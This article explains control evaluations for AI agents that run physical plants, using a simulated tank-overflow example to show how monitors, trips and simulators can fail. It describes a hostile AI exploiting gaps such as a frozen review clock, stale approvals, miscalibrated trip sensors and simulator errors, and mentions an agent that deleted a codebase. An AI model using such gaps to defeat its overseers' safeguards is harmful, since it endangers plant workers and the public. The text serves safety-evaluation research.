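# Control evaluations in simulation for AI systems that operate physical equipment

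## Why red-team tests of AI in physical plants run in simulation

A control evaluation tests whether the safeguards around an AI system would prevent harm if the system were trying to cause it. One group of people, the red team, acts for the AI and tries to cause the harm, sometimes with AI models doing part of the work. Another group, the blue team, designs and runs the safeguards: software that checks the AI's proposed actions, people who review doubtful cases, and limits on what the AI can reach. The result is the share of attempts that ended in harm. This rate means little without a measure of how much useful work the AI still did under the same safeguards, because a blue team can bring the rate to zero by blocking every action, which leaves no reason to run the AI.

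The usual examples of red-team tests come from software. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes a test of a coding assistant in which the red team controls the model that writes the code and tries to slip a backdoor past the blue team. The paper explains that such a test becomes necessary once a model is strong enough to do serious damage, because its developer can no longer argue that it is safe because it is weak. One alternative is to argue that the safeguards would hold even if the model were misaligned, meaning that it pursued aims its developer never intended.

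A control evaluation assumes that the AI is hostile, whether or not the evaluators believe it is, and the red team supplies the bad behaviour. The evaluators therefore don't have to find out how the AI would behave if left alone, which is getting harder to measure. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a survey of research priorities in AI safety, reports that models can now often detect that they are being tested, which makes test results less trustworthy. The problem returns if the red team uses a model as its attacker and that model performs below its ability.

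AI systems have begun to operate physical equipment. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) cites robot models such as RT-2 and OpenVLA, which connect images and language to physical action. If an AI can start a pump or move a robot arm, a successful red-team attack could cause a spill or an injury. Red teams can't cause that kind of harm for a test, so they run their attacks against a simulated plant.

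The word "control" has an older meaning in engineering, where it refers to keeping a running system near a desired state despite disturbances, usually by feedback. For example, a controller measures the level in a tank, compares it with the target, and adjusts the pump. A plant run by an AI agent has control in both senses. Ordinary feedback loops hold the level steady, and the blue team's safeguards are there in case the agent is trying to push it to a harmful level.

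### A tank, a pump and a trip

A simple example of the problem is an AI agent that controls the pump filling a single storage tank with hazardous liquid.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Cross-section of the tank | 10 m² |
| Normal level | 3.0 m |
| Level at which the independent trip acts | 3.8 m |
| Level at which the tank overflows | 4.0 m |
| Greatest pump flow | 0.05 m³ per second |

The level changes at a rate equal to the net flow divided by the cross-section:

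$$\frac{dh}{dt} = \frac{q_{in} - q_{out}}{A}$$

With the pump at full flow and nothing leaving the tank, the level rises at 0.05 / 10 = 0.005 m per second, or 5 mm per second. Starting from 3.0 m, it reaches the trip after 160 seconds and would reach the rim after 200.

An independent trip is a protective device that shuts equipment down without the AI's involvement, using its own sensor and actuator. This one cuts power to the pump when its level sensor reads 3.8 m. The rim is 0.2 m higher, which leaves room for 2 cubic metres of liquid, or 40 seconds of pumping.

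If the trip works perfectly, the agent cannot overflow the tank with this pump. A test is largely meant to find out whether the trip would work against an agent that is trying to defeat it. A trip is a protection function, and *PLCBench* (2026), a benchmark that measures whether AI agents can turn access to industrial controllers into lasting physical effects, cites Stuxnet, BlackEnergy and Triton as cases showing that attackers can affect physical operations through compromised control or protection functions.

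### What changes when the actions are physical

Software agents can do irreversible damage too. The Singapore AI Safety Institute records an agent that deleted a software company's entire codebase in July 2025. But an evaluator can let the red team damage a copy of a codebase, examine the results and start again with a new copy, which isn't possible with a tank of hazardous liquid.

This matters most when estimating how often attacks succeed. Suppose the blue team wants to show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 attack in 100 ends in an overflow. Even if every attempt fails, it needs about 300 independent attempts, because an attack that worked 1 time in 100 would still fail 300 times in a row in about 5 per cent of cases (0.99 to the power 300 is 0.049). No plant manager would approve 300 genuine attempts to overflow a tank of hazardous liquid. If one attempt succeeded, the next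 would also start in a damaged plant, so the results could not be combined to estimate a single success rate.

In a simulator the evaluator resets the level to 3.0 m and runs the next attempt. Thousands of runs may take only a night of computing, but they reduce only chance error. Singh and colleagues distinguish repeatability inside a test environment from correspondence with the real deployment, a distinction that is easy to forget when the run count is high. If the simulator has the wrong pump flow, the result will still be wrong after ten thousand runs, however precise it is.

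Timing also matters in a physical plant. Singh and colleagues point out that a correct action can destabilise a control loop if it arrives after its deadline. For the tank, an order to stop the pump helps at 150 seconds but is too late at 210. A monitor that takes four minutes to catch each harmful command would therefore not prevent an overflow, even if it caught every one.

Review is also harder in a physical plant because the process keeps running while a command is held. In software, a program usually stays as it was while a reviewer holds back a suspicious change. But suppose an agent has been filling a tank at full flow for good reasons and now sends the command to stop. If a safeguard holds that command for a minute while someone looks at it, the level rises another 0.3 m. Blocking a command is therefore not automatically the safe choice, because it leaves the previous command in force.

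An approval can also be out of date by the time the command runs. Suppose the agent asks to run the pump at full flow for 150 seconds when the tank level is 3.0 m. This would raise the level to 3.75 m, just below the trip, so a reviewer might reasonably approve it. But if liquid from another feed raises the level by 0.1 m before the pump starts, the same command would take it towards 3.85 m, and the trip would shut the pump down.

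Most of the red team's attempts will have to run in software. Trials on the real plant with water in the tank are useful for some tests, as are hardware-in-the-loop rigs, which connect real controllers to a simulated process. But both are slow, and Singh and colleagues note that connecting real devices introduces the possibility of physical damage. Water may also behave differently from the stored liquid, which might foam, give off vapour or foul a level sensor.

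### Simulators and what they leave out

A simulator is a program that computes how the physical system would respond to commands. It outputs a record of the system's behaviour over time, which *AI Simulation by Digital Twins* (Liu and David, 2025) calls a simulation trace. The tank equation above becomes a simulator if a computer applies it every tenth of a second. The agent sets a pump flow, the program computes the new level, and the trace is a list of levels.

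A digital twin is a simulator of one particular physical asset that takes in data from that asset. For example, a generic tank model uses textbook values for the pump, while the twin of a specific tank uses the flow its pump delivered last week. Liu and David see a further advantage in the link to the physical asset, because engineers can observe the real system, or experiment on it, to update the model where its information is missing or out of date.

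That advantage is weakest where a control evaluation needs it. If operators keep a tank's level between 2.8 and 3.2 m, the twin gets plenty of data about that range but may never have received a measurement at 4.0 m, where the tank overflows. The problem is worse if part of the twin is a model learned from data, because the results of such models can deteriorate quickly far from their training data (Feldkamp, Giabbanelli and David, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and Modeling & Simulation*). The equation for the tank is safer, because conservation of volume holds at 4.0 m as it does at 3.0 m, but the pump and the sensors may behave differently at that level.

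Fidelity is how closely a simulator reproduces the real system in the respects that matter to a stated claim. For a claim about overflow, an accurate figure for pump flow adds a lot, while a photorealistic picture of the tank adds nothing. Singh and colleagues likewise require separate validation of contact force in robot simulations, because a rendered image of a gripper closing on an object is no evidence about that force. A simulator can therefore be high-fidelity only for particular claims, and a vendor who uses the term should be asked which claims they mean.

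Every simulator leaves things out. Feldkamp and colleagues describe deciding what to include, and thus what to omit, as a difficult part of building any model. The physical behaviour that a simulator omits is called unmodeled dynamics. Liu and David list friction, air resistance, changes in light, noise, and sensor delays as typical omissions. The tank equation also omits some real behaviour: a pump spins down after someone cuts the power, its flow may fall as the level rises, liquid left in the pipe can keep draining into the tank, and the surface sloshes.

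The sim-to-real gap is the difference between what happens in the simulator and what would happen in the real system. It can arise because the simulator leaves out some of the system's dynamics, or because it uses wrong numbers for the parts it includes, such as a pump flow that is 10 per cent too low.

How closely a simulator must match the real plant depends on what the evaluator wants to learn. *NRT-Bench* (2026) is a red-team benchmark for control rooms in which five language-model agents, with roles such as reactor operator and turbine operator, run a plant together while an outside attacker sends them messages. It is related to control evaluations but not quite one, because the hostile party is the outsider. Its plant is "an abstract textual simulator" with a fixed list of variables and alarms, a deterministic rule that updates them at each tick, and an overall mode that is normal,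 abnormal or emergency. That looks adequate for testing whether an outsider can talk the agents into a bad decision, but it would be a poor basis for estimating how many seconds a real operator has before something overflows.

### Harm that could not happen, and harm the test misses

A simulated test can report harm that could not happen in the plant. Suppose a simulator of the tank omits the trip. The red team runs the pump at full flow, the level reaches 4.0 m after 200 seconds, and the evaluator records an overflow. In the plant, the trip would have cut the power at 160 seconds. The omission may have been deliberate, since a blue team may want to know whether its monitors are enough without the trip. In that case the result describes the monitors, and it would be a mistake to quote it as the plant's overflow rate.

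Wrong physics can do the same with less warning. Suppose the plant continuously draws 0.02 cubic metres a second from the tank, but the simulator leaves this out. The red team runs the pump at full flow for 250 seconds. The simulated level, again with no trip, passes the rim at 200 seconds. The real level rises at 3 mm a second and reaches 3.75 m, so the tank does not overflow even if the trip does not work. A simulator-only success is an attack that works in the simulator because of a modelling error but would fail in the plant.

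*PLCBench* concerns programmable logic controllers, the industrial computers that drive pumps and valves, and it names three ways a valid command can fail to have a lasting physical effect. The command may be irrelevant to the process, as when it opens a valve on an empty line. The controller's own logic may overwrite it, as when a level-control loop resets the pump speed a moment later. The effect may also be short-lived, as when full flow raises the tank level by 0.1 m over 20 seconds and then stops. An evaluation that counts accepted commands as harm will therefore report much harm that never occurred.

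The opposite error is to miss harm that could happen. Suppose the simulator now includes the trip and gives its sensor the true level. In every run the pump stops at 160 seconds and the overflow rate is zero. In the plant, however, the sensor reads 0.25 m low. When the liquid reaches the rim at 4.0 m, the sensor reads 3.75 m. The level cannot rise any further, so the reading never reaches the trip's 3.8 m threshold, and the pump runs until somebody notices. Any sensor that reads more than 0.2 m low has the same effect, and a simulator with perfect sensors will not reveal it however many attacks the red team tries.

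Singh and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a model that controls a robot arm passes a large set of simulated tests and then makes unsafe contact on the real machine. The failure does not appear in simulation because the simulator has an idealised gripper and a clock without jitter.

The simulator's clock needs particular scrutiny in control evaluations, because many safeguards take time to reach a decision. If the simulator advances only when the agent issues a command, the plant is frozen during review, and a reviewer can take three minutes over a decision without the level changing. In the real plant, with the pump at full flow, the level would change by 0.9 m in those three minutes, which is more than the distance from the normal level to the trip. A safeguard that relies on a person deciding quickly will therefore pass the test even if that person is too slow.

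When a simulator reports harm that could not happen in the plant, the blue team tightens safeguards that were already good enough, which reduces the useful work the AI can do. The red team may also stop looking for real attacks once it has found an easy one that works only in simulation. Missing harm that could happen is clearly worse, because it leads to an AI running a plant with inadequate safeguards. A simulator can make both errors, and they can cancel out in the overall rate of harm. If 5 of 100 attacks cause an overflow in the simulator and 5 of the same 100 would do so in the plant, the rates match, but they may not be the same 5 attacks, and the blue team may spend its effort on the wrong ones.

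Leaving something out of a simulator can overstate one harm and understate another, so the evaluator has to decide which harms matter before choosing what to omit. Missing a harm is worse than raising a false alarm, so if only one kind of harm matters, it often works to make the simulator pessimistic about it. For example, leaving out the steady draw from the tank overstates the level, which is cautious for overflow. But if downstream equipment depends on the tank, the evaluator may also care about it running empty, and the simulator will miss that harm because a tank with no outflow never runs dry.

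## Deciding what the test is meant to show

An evaluator should write down the claim that the results are meant to support before choosing a simulator, because the claim determines what the simulator can safely leave out. "The agent is safe" is too vague to guide that choice. Singh and colleagues propose a form for such claims, which in plain words runs as follows:

> The system had this property, with this much uncertainty, over the runs executed in this test setup, under these assumptions, with these interventions and this method of measurement. The result supports a claim about deployment only as far as the assumptions justify it.

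This separates what happened in the test from what would happen in the plant. For the tank, the test result might be "In a simulator that includes the trip and gives it a perfect sensor, none of 1,000 attacks caused an overflow," which anyone with the logs can check. "The agent cannot overflow the tank" is a prediction about the plant and can't be checked from the logs alone. Singh and colleagues call it over-claiming to treat the test result as that prediction.

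In a control evaluation, "the system" means the agent together with its safeguards, so the claim has to include which safeguards were running. "The runs executed" limits the claim to conditions that occurred in those runs. If a simulator can add liquid from a second feed but no run used that feed, the result is no evidence about it.

### The six assumptions

Singh and colleagues sort the assumptions into six kinds: fidelity, coverage, observability, containment, transfer and governance.

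Fidelity assumptions are claims about which physical and digital behaviour the simulator reproduces, such as sensor calibration and communication delays. If a tank simulator models a perfect level sensor but the real sensor reads 0.25 m low, the assumption about calibration is false.

Coverage assumptions state which events and attacker positions the runs included. An attacker position is the access the attacker starts with. An agent that can only set the pump flow is in a weaker position than one that can also write the shift log a reviewer relies on. Testing the weaker position provides no evidence about the stronger one.

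Observability assumptions concern what the measurements can miss. If the evaluator's log stores the sensor's reading instead of the true level, a sensor that reads low would make an overflow look like a safe run.

Containment assumptions limit the harm the test itself could do. They can fail even for a simulator if someone connects it to the plant's live data through a link that also carries commands. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026), which draws lessons from security incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, proposes a trial in which the task description describes the environment as offline, but the agent can reach a decoy network. The agent should notice the mismatch, stop and report it. In a control evaluation the agent is hostile by design, so the evaluator can't rely on it to stop and has to test the isolation directly.

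Transfer assumptions are the reasons for expecting a result from the simulated runs to hold in the plant. A simulator may match a tank well on the day it is calibrated, but a claim about the same tank with a new pump, or about a similar tank next door, needs a further reason.

Governance assumptions cover who may review the records and how the result enters the decision to deploy. These assumptions matter because, as Singh and colleagues point out, omitting failed scenarios from a report can change what the result appears to cover, even if every run in the report is authentic.

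Writing the assumptions down also makes later failures easier to interpret. If a robot hits something only when its model responds late, the timing assumption was wrong, and the evaluator knows what to fix. Without the list, people would argue about whether the simulator was "realistic".

### The weakest-link rule

Singh and colleagues then grade the evidence as Strong, Moderate, Weak or Absent on fifteen dimensions, including timing, observability, the realism of the plant model and evidence of transfer to the real system. Strong requires documented measurements that a reviewer can inspect, while Moderate means the capability is documented and plausible but its validation is incomplete. If there is too little public evidence for a grade, the dimension counts as Absent. Each grade is relative to a particular claim, so the same simulator can be Strong on timing for one claim and Weak for another.

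The lowest grade among the dimensions that a claim needs sets the highest grade the claim can have:

$$\mathcal{L}(D) = \min_{d \in \mathrm{Rel}(D)} e(d)$$

Here $D$ is the deployment claim, $e(d)$ is the grade on dimension $d$, and $\mathrm{Rel}(D)$ is the set of dimensions whose failure alone would invalidate the argument for $D$.

Suppose a claim about tank overflow depends on plant realism, observability and timing. The first two are rated Strong, but timing is rated Weak because the simulator's clock stops while a person reviews a command. The claim is then at most Weak. Running another ten thousand attacks or measuring the pump flow more accurately would not raise that rating, so the evaluator should spend the money on improving the timing.

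One of their worked cases concerns software that detects attacks on a water plant. The evidence comes from SWaT, a physical water-treatment testbed with real controllers and instruments, and the claim is that a detector that performs well on SWaT would protect a different plant. Observability is rated Strong because the testbed keeps full records of the process, and containment and network realism are also Strong. But the other plant may have a different layout and give attackers different access, so the evidence that the tested attacks represent the ones it would face is Weak. The evidence for transfer between plants is also Weak. The claim about the other plant is therefore rated Weak, and both of these ratings would have to improve before the claim's rating could.

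The remedy in this case is to claim less. If the claim is only that the detector behaved this way on this plant under these attacks, the evaluator doesn't have to show that the result transfers to other plants. The evaluator still has to show that the measurements were sound and that each period was correctly labeled as attack or normal. The case illustrates the grading, and Singh and colleagues report no new detection experiment.

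Choosing $\mathrm{Rel}(D)$ takes the most judgement. An evaluator who wants a better grade could leave out an awkward dimension. Singh and colleagues forbid this and ask for a reason drawn from the hazards and threats, but two honest evaluators could still draw up different lists. The one legitimate way to shorten the list is to rest the safety argument on a different part of the system. For example, if the claim about overflow rests on the independent trip, it depends on the trip's sensor, response time and ability to stop the pump, and no longer on how well the simulator reproduces the agent's own view of the tank. That dependency returns if the trip shares a sensor with the agent.

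The grade is not a probability of safety. It has no numerical scale, so two claims graded Weak may carry very different risks, and Singh and colleagues add that it sets no lower bound on the system's reliability. Strong grades throughout don't prove a claim either, because parts that pass separately can fail together. For example, if the trip sensor reads 0.15 m low, the pump stops at a true level of 3.95 m instead of 3.80 m, and the tank doesn't overflow. If the sensor is accurate but 0.6 cubic metres drain from the pipe after the pump stops, the level rises from 3.80 m to 3.86 m, which is also safe. If both happen, the level reaches 4.01 m and the tank overflows.

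Singh and colleagues also graded eleven families of test environment against typical deployment claims. No family was graded Strong on sensing, plant realism or transfer to the real system. A particular setup can earn a higher grade than its family if its owners have made the necessary measurements, but an evaluator who buys a standard simulator should expect to make them.

### Four claims, from least to most demanding

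Evaluators usually want to support one of four claims. The table lists them in rising order of the fidelity they need.

| Claim | What the simulator has to get right |
|---|---|
| An attack route exists | The steps of one attack |
| Safeguard A beats safeguard B | Which of the two allows less harm |
| Harm stays below a stated rate | The share of attacks that succeed |
| No attack succeeds | Every route to harm that the plant offers |

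One example is enough to show that an attack route exists. Engineers call the search for such an example falsification. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes a safety property as a statement that some bad event will not occur, which a single concrete counterexample can refute. The simulator only has to be accurate about the things the counterexample depends on. For example, a crude tank model is enough if the attack consists of persuading a reviewer to approve 250 seconds of full flow.

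A comparison of two safeguards can still be correct when the simulator's errors affect both alike. If the simulated pump is 10 per cent too weak, both safeguards get slightly more time than they should, but the better one will probably still perform better. Singh and colleagues describe SIMPLER, a check for robots that runs paired real and simulated tasks to see whether the robots' control policies rank in the same order in simulation as in reality.

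Some errors favour one safeguard, though. Suppose safeguard A is a person who catches 95 of 100 attacks but takes 240 seconds to review each one while the pump keeps running, and safeguard B is an automatic check that catches 80, each within a second. The evaluator compares them with the trip left out. In a simulator whose clock stops during review, A allows 5 overflows and B allows 20. In the plant, the tank overflows after 200 seconds, before A's reviewer has finished, so A allows all 100.

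Comparing two systems can also take more runs than showing that one system's harm rate is below a limit, even though the comparison needs less fidelity. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that if one system causes harm in 1 per cent of trials and another in 0.5 per cent, an evaluator needs about 3,679 trials of each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. That is about twelve times as many trials per system as the roughly 300 harmless trials needed to rule out a harm rate of 1 per cent.

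An evaluator who claims that harm stays below a stated rate has to say what the rate is a share of. Corso and colleagues define the probability of failure over disturbances that have a known or estimated likelihood, such as the behaviour of other traffic. A hostile agent will favour attacks it expects to work rather than pick them at random from such a distribution. The rate therefore applies to a particular attack policy, the rule the red team's AI uses to choose its actions in each situation. A different attack policy may give a much higher rate against the same safeguards.

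Kaur warns that if a red team makes a hundred attempts, each informed by the one before, they count as a single trial because they are not independent. A second trial requires starting again with a different operator or random seed and carrying nothing over from the first.

The claim that no attack succeeds is the hardest to support. Corso and colleagues note that proving no failure exists by sampling a system from the outside may take a prohibitively large, possibly infinite, number of runs. *Part-X*, a paper on a search algorithm that samples in this way, says that falsification (searching for failures) gives no guarantee when the testing budget runs out, which is a major obstacle to using it in certification. The paper's algorithm estimates a bound on the probability that failures exist and the regions where they may occur. But when the search runs in a simulator, the bound covers only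 failures that the simulator can produce.

The test also needs a capable red team. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) argues that a red team's failure is strong evidence only if the red team is better than the AI at getting round the safeguards. Human red teams have some advantages, such as being able to learn from failed attacks and use information the AI lacks. But the paper identifies no reliable way to show that a red team is better than the AI, and expresses doubt that it could be once AI systems are capable enough.

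For a physical plant, an engineering argument is often a better basis for this claim than a search. For the tank, the evaluator would have to show that the trip works and that nothing the agent can reach affects it, which is much less work than searching every sequence of commands.

### Checking a found attack and trusting a clean result

An attack found in simulation comes with a list of commands and a predicted outcome, so an evaluator can replay it somewhere more trustworthy. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) automates this step. A neural network helps find candidate failures, and the program simulates each one in the full model of the system. If the system never enters an unsafe state there, the program marks the candidate as spurious, excludes it and searches again. A candidate that survives this check is more credible, but the full model is still a model,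 so the failure may not occur in the real system.

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) compared simulated tests of a self-driving car with tests of a real one. They built a simulated copy of a test track in California and varied how a pedestrian hesitated while crossing in front of the turning car. They then ran selected cases on the track with a real car and a pedestrian dummy. Of the cases that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5 per cent were unsafe on the track, and one ended in a collision with the dummy. Of the cases that were safe in simulation, 93.3 per cent were safe on the track, and none led to a collision.

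The 93.3 per cent figure is less reassuring than it looks, because it comes from a single scenario in which nobody was trying to exploit the simulator's errors. A hostile agent would look for the other 6.7 per cent, where the simulator was wrong. The cases that were unsafe in simulation are easier to deal with, because the engineers could run each suspected failure on the track and discard the ones that did not recur.

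Records may help where a real trial would be too dangerous. In *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation*, Kim, Shenoy and colleagues (2021) search real driving data for moments that match a simulated failure and check whether the failure persists with the real sensor data. A plant's logs could be used the same way to check parts of a simulated attack. They might show how fast the level rose the last time the pump ran at full flow, though probably not what happens at 4.0 m.

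If no attack succeeds in simulation, the evaluator has no successful attack to replay. The result can be trusted only as far as the simulator accurately modelled every attack the red team tried, and it is not evidence about attack routes the simulator cannot represent. Physical trials have a milder version of the same limit. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that trials without incident do not establish universal safety, because the evidence covers only the conditions tested.

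Kaur quantifies this difference. Suppose a test is meant to show whether a system can produce a harmful result at all, and it wrongly reports one with probability $\varepsilon$. A reproduced finding then multiplies the odds that the system can produce one by $1/\varepsilon$, which is 20 if $\varepsilon$ is 0.05. When harm is rare, a clean result barely changes the odds, however many trials were run. Attacks that succeed only in the simulator raise $\varepsilon$, so replaying a found attack makes it much stronger evidence.

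Many clean trials can provide more evidence than a single observed harm if the question is how often harm occurs. At a harm rate of 1 per cent, Kaur finds that 520 clean trials carry 1.4 times as much evidence as one observed harm, because harm at that rate would probably have appeared in that many trials. This holds only for the conditions tested. Harmful situations may be very rare in the test and common in the plant, so a clean result places no upper limit on harm in deployment without an assumption linking the two. This is a serious problem with a hostile agent, which would try to bring those situations about.

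### Choosing the harm endpoint

The harm endpoint is the event that the evaluation counts as harm. An attack on the tank is a chain of events: the controller accepts a command, the liquid rises past the trip level and overflows, vapour spreads and perhaps ignites, and people are hurt. The evaluator can choose any of these events as the endpoint. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* allows for this by describing the red team's goal as causing "(a proxy for) harm".

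A common choice is loss of containment, the engineering term for hazardous material escaping from the vessel or pipe that should hold it. (The containment assumption is a separate idea, about keeping the test itself harmless.) The evaluator needs the tank's dimensions, the flows, the sensors and the timing of the safeguards to simulate the tank up to the point where it overflows. Simulating an explosion would also require the spread of the vapour, the ignition sources and the workers' positions, all of which are much harder to check against measurements.

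Stopping early works because the later harm cannot happen without the earlier event. If every explosion in question requires an overflow, then

$$P(\text{explosion}) \le P(\text{overflow})$$

and a limit on overflows is also a limit on explosions. *Safety Cases* (2024) uses similar reasoning for AI systems in general. A red team designs simpler proxy tasks, chosen so that a system which fails them could not carry out the full harmful plan.

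The inequality fails if the harm can happen another way. Vapour might escape through a vent while the level is normal, and a test that counts only overflows would miss it. The evaluator can widen the endpoint to any release from the tank, but the simulation must then model the vent.

The evaluator gives up any claim about severity. Suppose that in 100 attacks, safeguard A allows 5 overflows of 20 minutes each and safeguard B allows 10 overflows of 10 seconds each. A looks better on a count of overflows, but at full flow its overflows spill 300 cubic metres in total and B's spill 5. Recording the volume spilled would easily correct this mistake, but it still wouldn't show how many people would be hurt. Kaur takes the relevant condition from medicine, where a substitute measure supports claims about the real outcome only if it predicts that outcome in the population of interest. Knowing that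 explosions require an overflow is enough to put an upper limit on explosions, but estimating injuries requires evidence of how overflows lead to them.

The endpoint should be precise enough for a program to score. Corso and colleagues describe temporal logic, a notation for statements about how quantities change over time. In that notation, the requirement that the tank not overflow during a run of length $T$ seconds is

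$$\Box_{[0,T]}\,(h < 4.0)$$

where the box means "at every moment in the interval" and $h$ is the level in metres. The choice of $T$ matters, since a run that stops at 150 seconds cannot show an overflow at 200. The same notation yields a margin, which here is the smallest value of $4.0 - h$ during the run. A run that peaks at 3.10 m and one that peaks at 3.97 m both pass, but if the simulator's level can be wrong by 0.05 m, the evaluator should not count the higher one as safe.

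Before the first run, evaluators should define the outcome they will measure. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* recommends registering the main outcomes and stopping conditions in advance. Otherwise, an evaluator who finds three small overflows could decide that only spills above 100 litres count, and report a harm rate of zero.

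## Choosing between simulators, hardware rigs and physical testbeds

After writing down the claim and the harm endpoint, the evaluator can choose where to run the attacks. The options range from a software simulation of the process to a real machine that the testers accept may be destroyed. Each step towards hardware replaces an assumption with a real part, but usually makes runs slower and harder to repeat.

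| Environment | What it makes real | What it still assumes | Repeating a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process simulation alone | The agent and the software safeguards | The physics, sensors, controllers and network | Fast, with many copies at once |
| Process simulation with an emulated control network | Also the messages between devices | The physics, the sensors and the behaviour of real controllers | Restart a copy |
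| Hardware-in-the-loop | Also the controllers, and protective devices if the rig includes them | The physics and the sensors | At plant speed, one run per rig |
| Small working plant | Also the pumps, tanks, sensors and water | That a larger or different plant would behave alike | At plant speed, with an operator to restore the plant |
| Destruction of a spare asset | Also the damage | That other assets would fail in the same way | Once per asset |

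### Simulating the process, with or without its control network

With process simulation alone, the agent and the blue team's monitors can be the same software that the plant will use, while a program simulates everything physical. In the tank example, the agent sends a pump setting and the program applies the tank equation. No controller rejects the setting, no message arrives late, and no feedback loop resets the pump a moment later. This is good enough for finding out how long a reviewer has before the tank overflows, but it can't show whether a harmful command would reach the pump, because in the program every command does.

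Some studies fill this gap with declared rules. Dursunoglu and Sulkalar (2026), in *Closing the Applied Cybersecurity Gap in Critical Infrastructure*, ran 2,160 trials on three simulated water networks. Rules determined whether an attacker broke in and reached the control equipment, and a hydraulic simulation then computed pressures and tank levels with and without the attack. On one network, the attacker broke in during 247 of 720 trials, reached the equipment in 172 and caused a physical impact in 137. Impacts therefore occurred in 19 per cent of all trials, 55 per cent of trials with a break-in and 80 per cent of trials in which the attacker reached the equipment. The first two figures depend heavily on how often the rules allowed the attacker to reach the equipment.

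Dursunoglu and Sulkalar acknowledge that the link they found between weak security and physical impact comes partly from the design of the simulation, and that their results are not a calibrated measure of how well real security controls work. A control evaluation would have the same problem if it gave a monitor an 80 per cent chance of blocking each harmful command, because the result would depend on that assumed figure. To avoid this, the monitor has to run as real software against real attempts.

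An emulated control network adds software copies of the controllers, the operator's screen and the messages between them. Engineers who build one for security work sometimes call it a cyber twin. *A Cyber-Twin Based Honeypot for Gathering Threat Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes this from a digital twin, which is used for tasks such as operator training and process evaluation. A cyber twin is used to study the effects of attacks and to train people to defend the plant.

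In *Gamifying Education and Research on ICS Security*, Antonioli, Ghaeini and colleagues (2017) describe an emulation of part of a water-treatment plant, with two tanks, four controllers and an operator's screen. It used the same network layout and industrial protocol as the real plant. They built it for the online round of a contest and gave each attack team its own copy on a cloud machine, so damage by one team didn't affect the others.

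The copy reproduced only the plant's hydraulics and supported only part of the protocol. Some teams' attacks crashed it, and they had to wait for a restart. An evaluator should discard a run that ends in such a crash, because it is neither a harm nor a success for the safeguards. Antonioli and colleagues also found it hard to block every route they had not meant attackers to use. If a red team breaks into the server that hosts the simulation, the result is not evidence about the plant.

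### Putting real controllers in the loop

In a hardware-in-the-loop rig, a real controller runs the plant's own program while a computer simulates the process. For the tank, the computer calculates the level, sends the controller the electrical signal a level sensor would send, and reads the controller's output to determine whether the pump should be running. Engineers can connect a real trip relay in the same way. Tests on the rig therefore include the controller's real timing and its real handling of bad or missing data.

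In a hardware rig, a computer still generates the level signal, so the rig, like a simulator, won't reproduce a faulty level sensor unless someone adds the error to the signal.

A rig also runs at the speed of the plant, because a real controller can't be sped up. An attack that takes 200 seconds to overflow the tank in the plant also takes 200 seconds on the rig. If reloading the controller takes another 100 seconds, the 300 harmless attempts needed to rule out a harm rate of 1 per cent take 25 hours, and a second rig would halve that. The reload is necessary because a controller keeps settings in memory. If the evaluator resets only the simulated level, a change from one attack can carry over into the next, and the attempts are no longer independent.

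### The SWaT Security Showdown

A physical testbed is a small working plant, so its physics is real rather than simulated. SWaT, the water-treatment testbed at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, has six stages and 42 sensors and actuators, and is designed to purify at least 5 US gallons (19 litres) of water a minute. In 2016 and 2017 iTrust, the university's cybersecurity research centre, held the SWaT Security Showdown there, a contest in which independent teams attacked the plant while defence teams tried to detect the attacks.

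*Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest on Industrial Control Systems* (Adepu and Mathur, 2018) covers the 2016 and 2017 events. Six attack teams and six defence teams from universities and companies took part in 2016, and five attack teams and four defence teams in 2017. The organisers gave the attackers technical details of the plant and public papers on the defences a month in advance. Each attack team had three hours to launch attacks in 2016. In 2017 each had two hours to demonstrate attacks it had prepared in two earlier four-hour sessions.

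The defence teams could raise an alarm but could not block a command or stop a pump, so the contest measured detection. A control evaluation would also need to test whether each alarm came early enough to prevent the harm.

Each attack team chose a profile that limited what it could do. A "cybercriminal" had remote access to a machine on the plant's network and ordinary hacking tools, while an "insider" had physical access, engineering software and administrator accounts. Insiders made 16 of the 18 scored attacks in 2016 and 14 of the 31 in 2017. An AI agent that runs a plant is closer to the insider, since it starts with legitimate control of the equipment, though it can't physically tamper with it by, for example, unplugging a cable. A test of an AI operator has to allow attacks from the operator's screen, although one defence team complained that even insiders should not have been allowed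 to attack from there, because an operator can do almost anything from that screen.

The judges in 2016 scored each successful attack by a formula that Antonioli and colleagues give:

$$s = g \times c \times d \times p$$

Here $g$ is the value of the target, from 100 to 200 points, and $c$ is how precisely the attacker controlled it, from 0.2 for random interference to 1 for setting it to a value the judges chose. The profile factor $p$ is 2 for a cybercriminal, 1.5 for an insider and 1 for an attacker with the powers of both. The stealth factor is $d = 2 - x/6$, where $x$ is the number of detection systems, out of six, that raised an alarm.

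Controlling the level in a tank was worth 160 points. An insider who did so precisely and triggered two of the six systems would score 160 × 1 × 1.67 × 1.5 = 400. Triggering none would raise the score to 480, and triggering all six would cut it to 240. This scoring suits a contest, but in a control evaluation, an attack that the safeguards stop in time should count as no harm, however difficult it was. The formula also rewards attackers for choosing harder methods, whereas a hostile AI would use the easiest one that worked.

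Teams earned points only for effects they could undo, and the judges stopped attacks before they did damage. For example, the judges halted an attack on chemical dosing before the water quality fell. So even on a working plant, the final harm was predicted rather than observed.

Stopping attacks early also left some questions unanswered. One attack in 2016 cut off data from a controller. Adepu and Mathur believe it would have disturbed the process if it had continued, but they can't tell whether their detector would then have picked it up. An evaluator with a simulator of the same plant could load the plant's recorded state from the moment the judges stepped in and continue the attack from there.

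### How many attacks the detectors caught

Adepu and Mathur built one of the detectors, Water Defense, which checks rules that follow from the plant's design, such as the rule that water should be flowing through an open valve. By 2017 they had a second version with the same rules. The first ran inside the controllers, while the second took its readings from the historian, the server that archives the plant's data.

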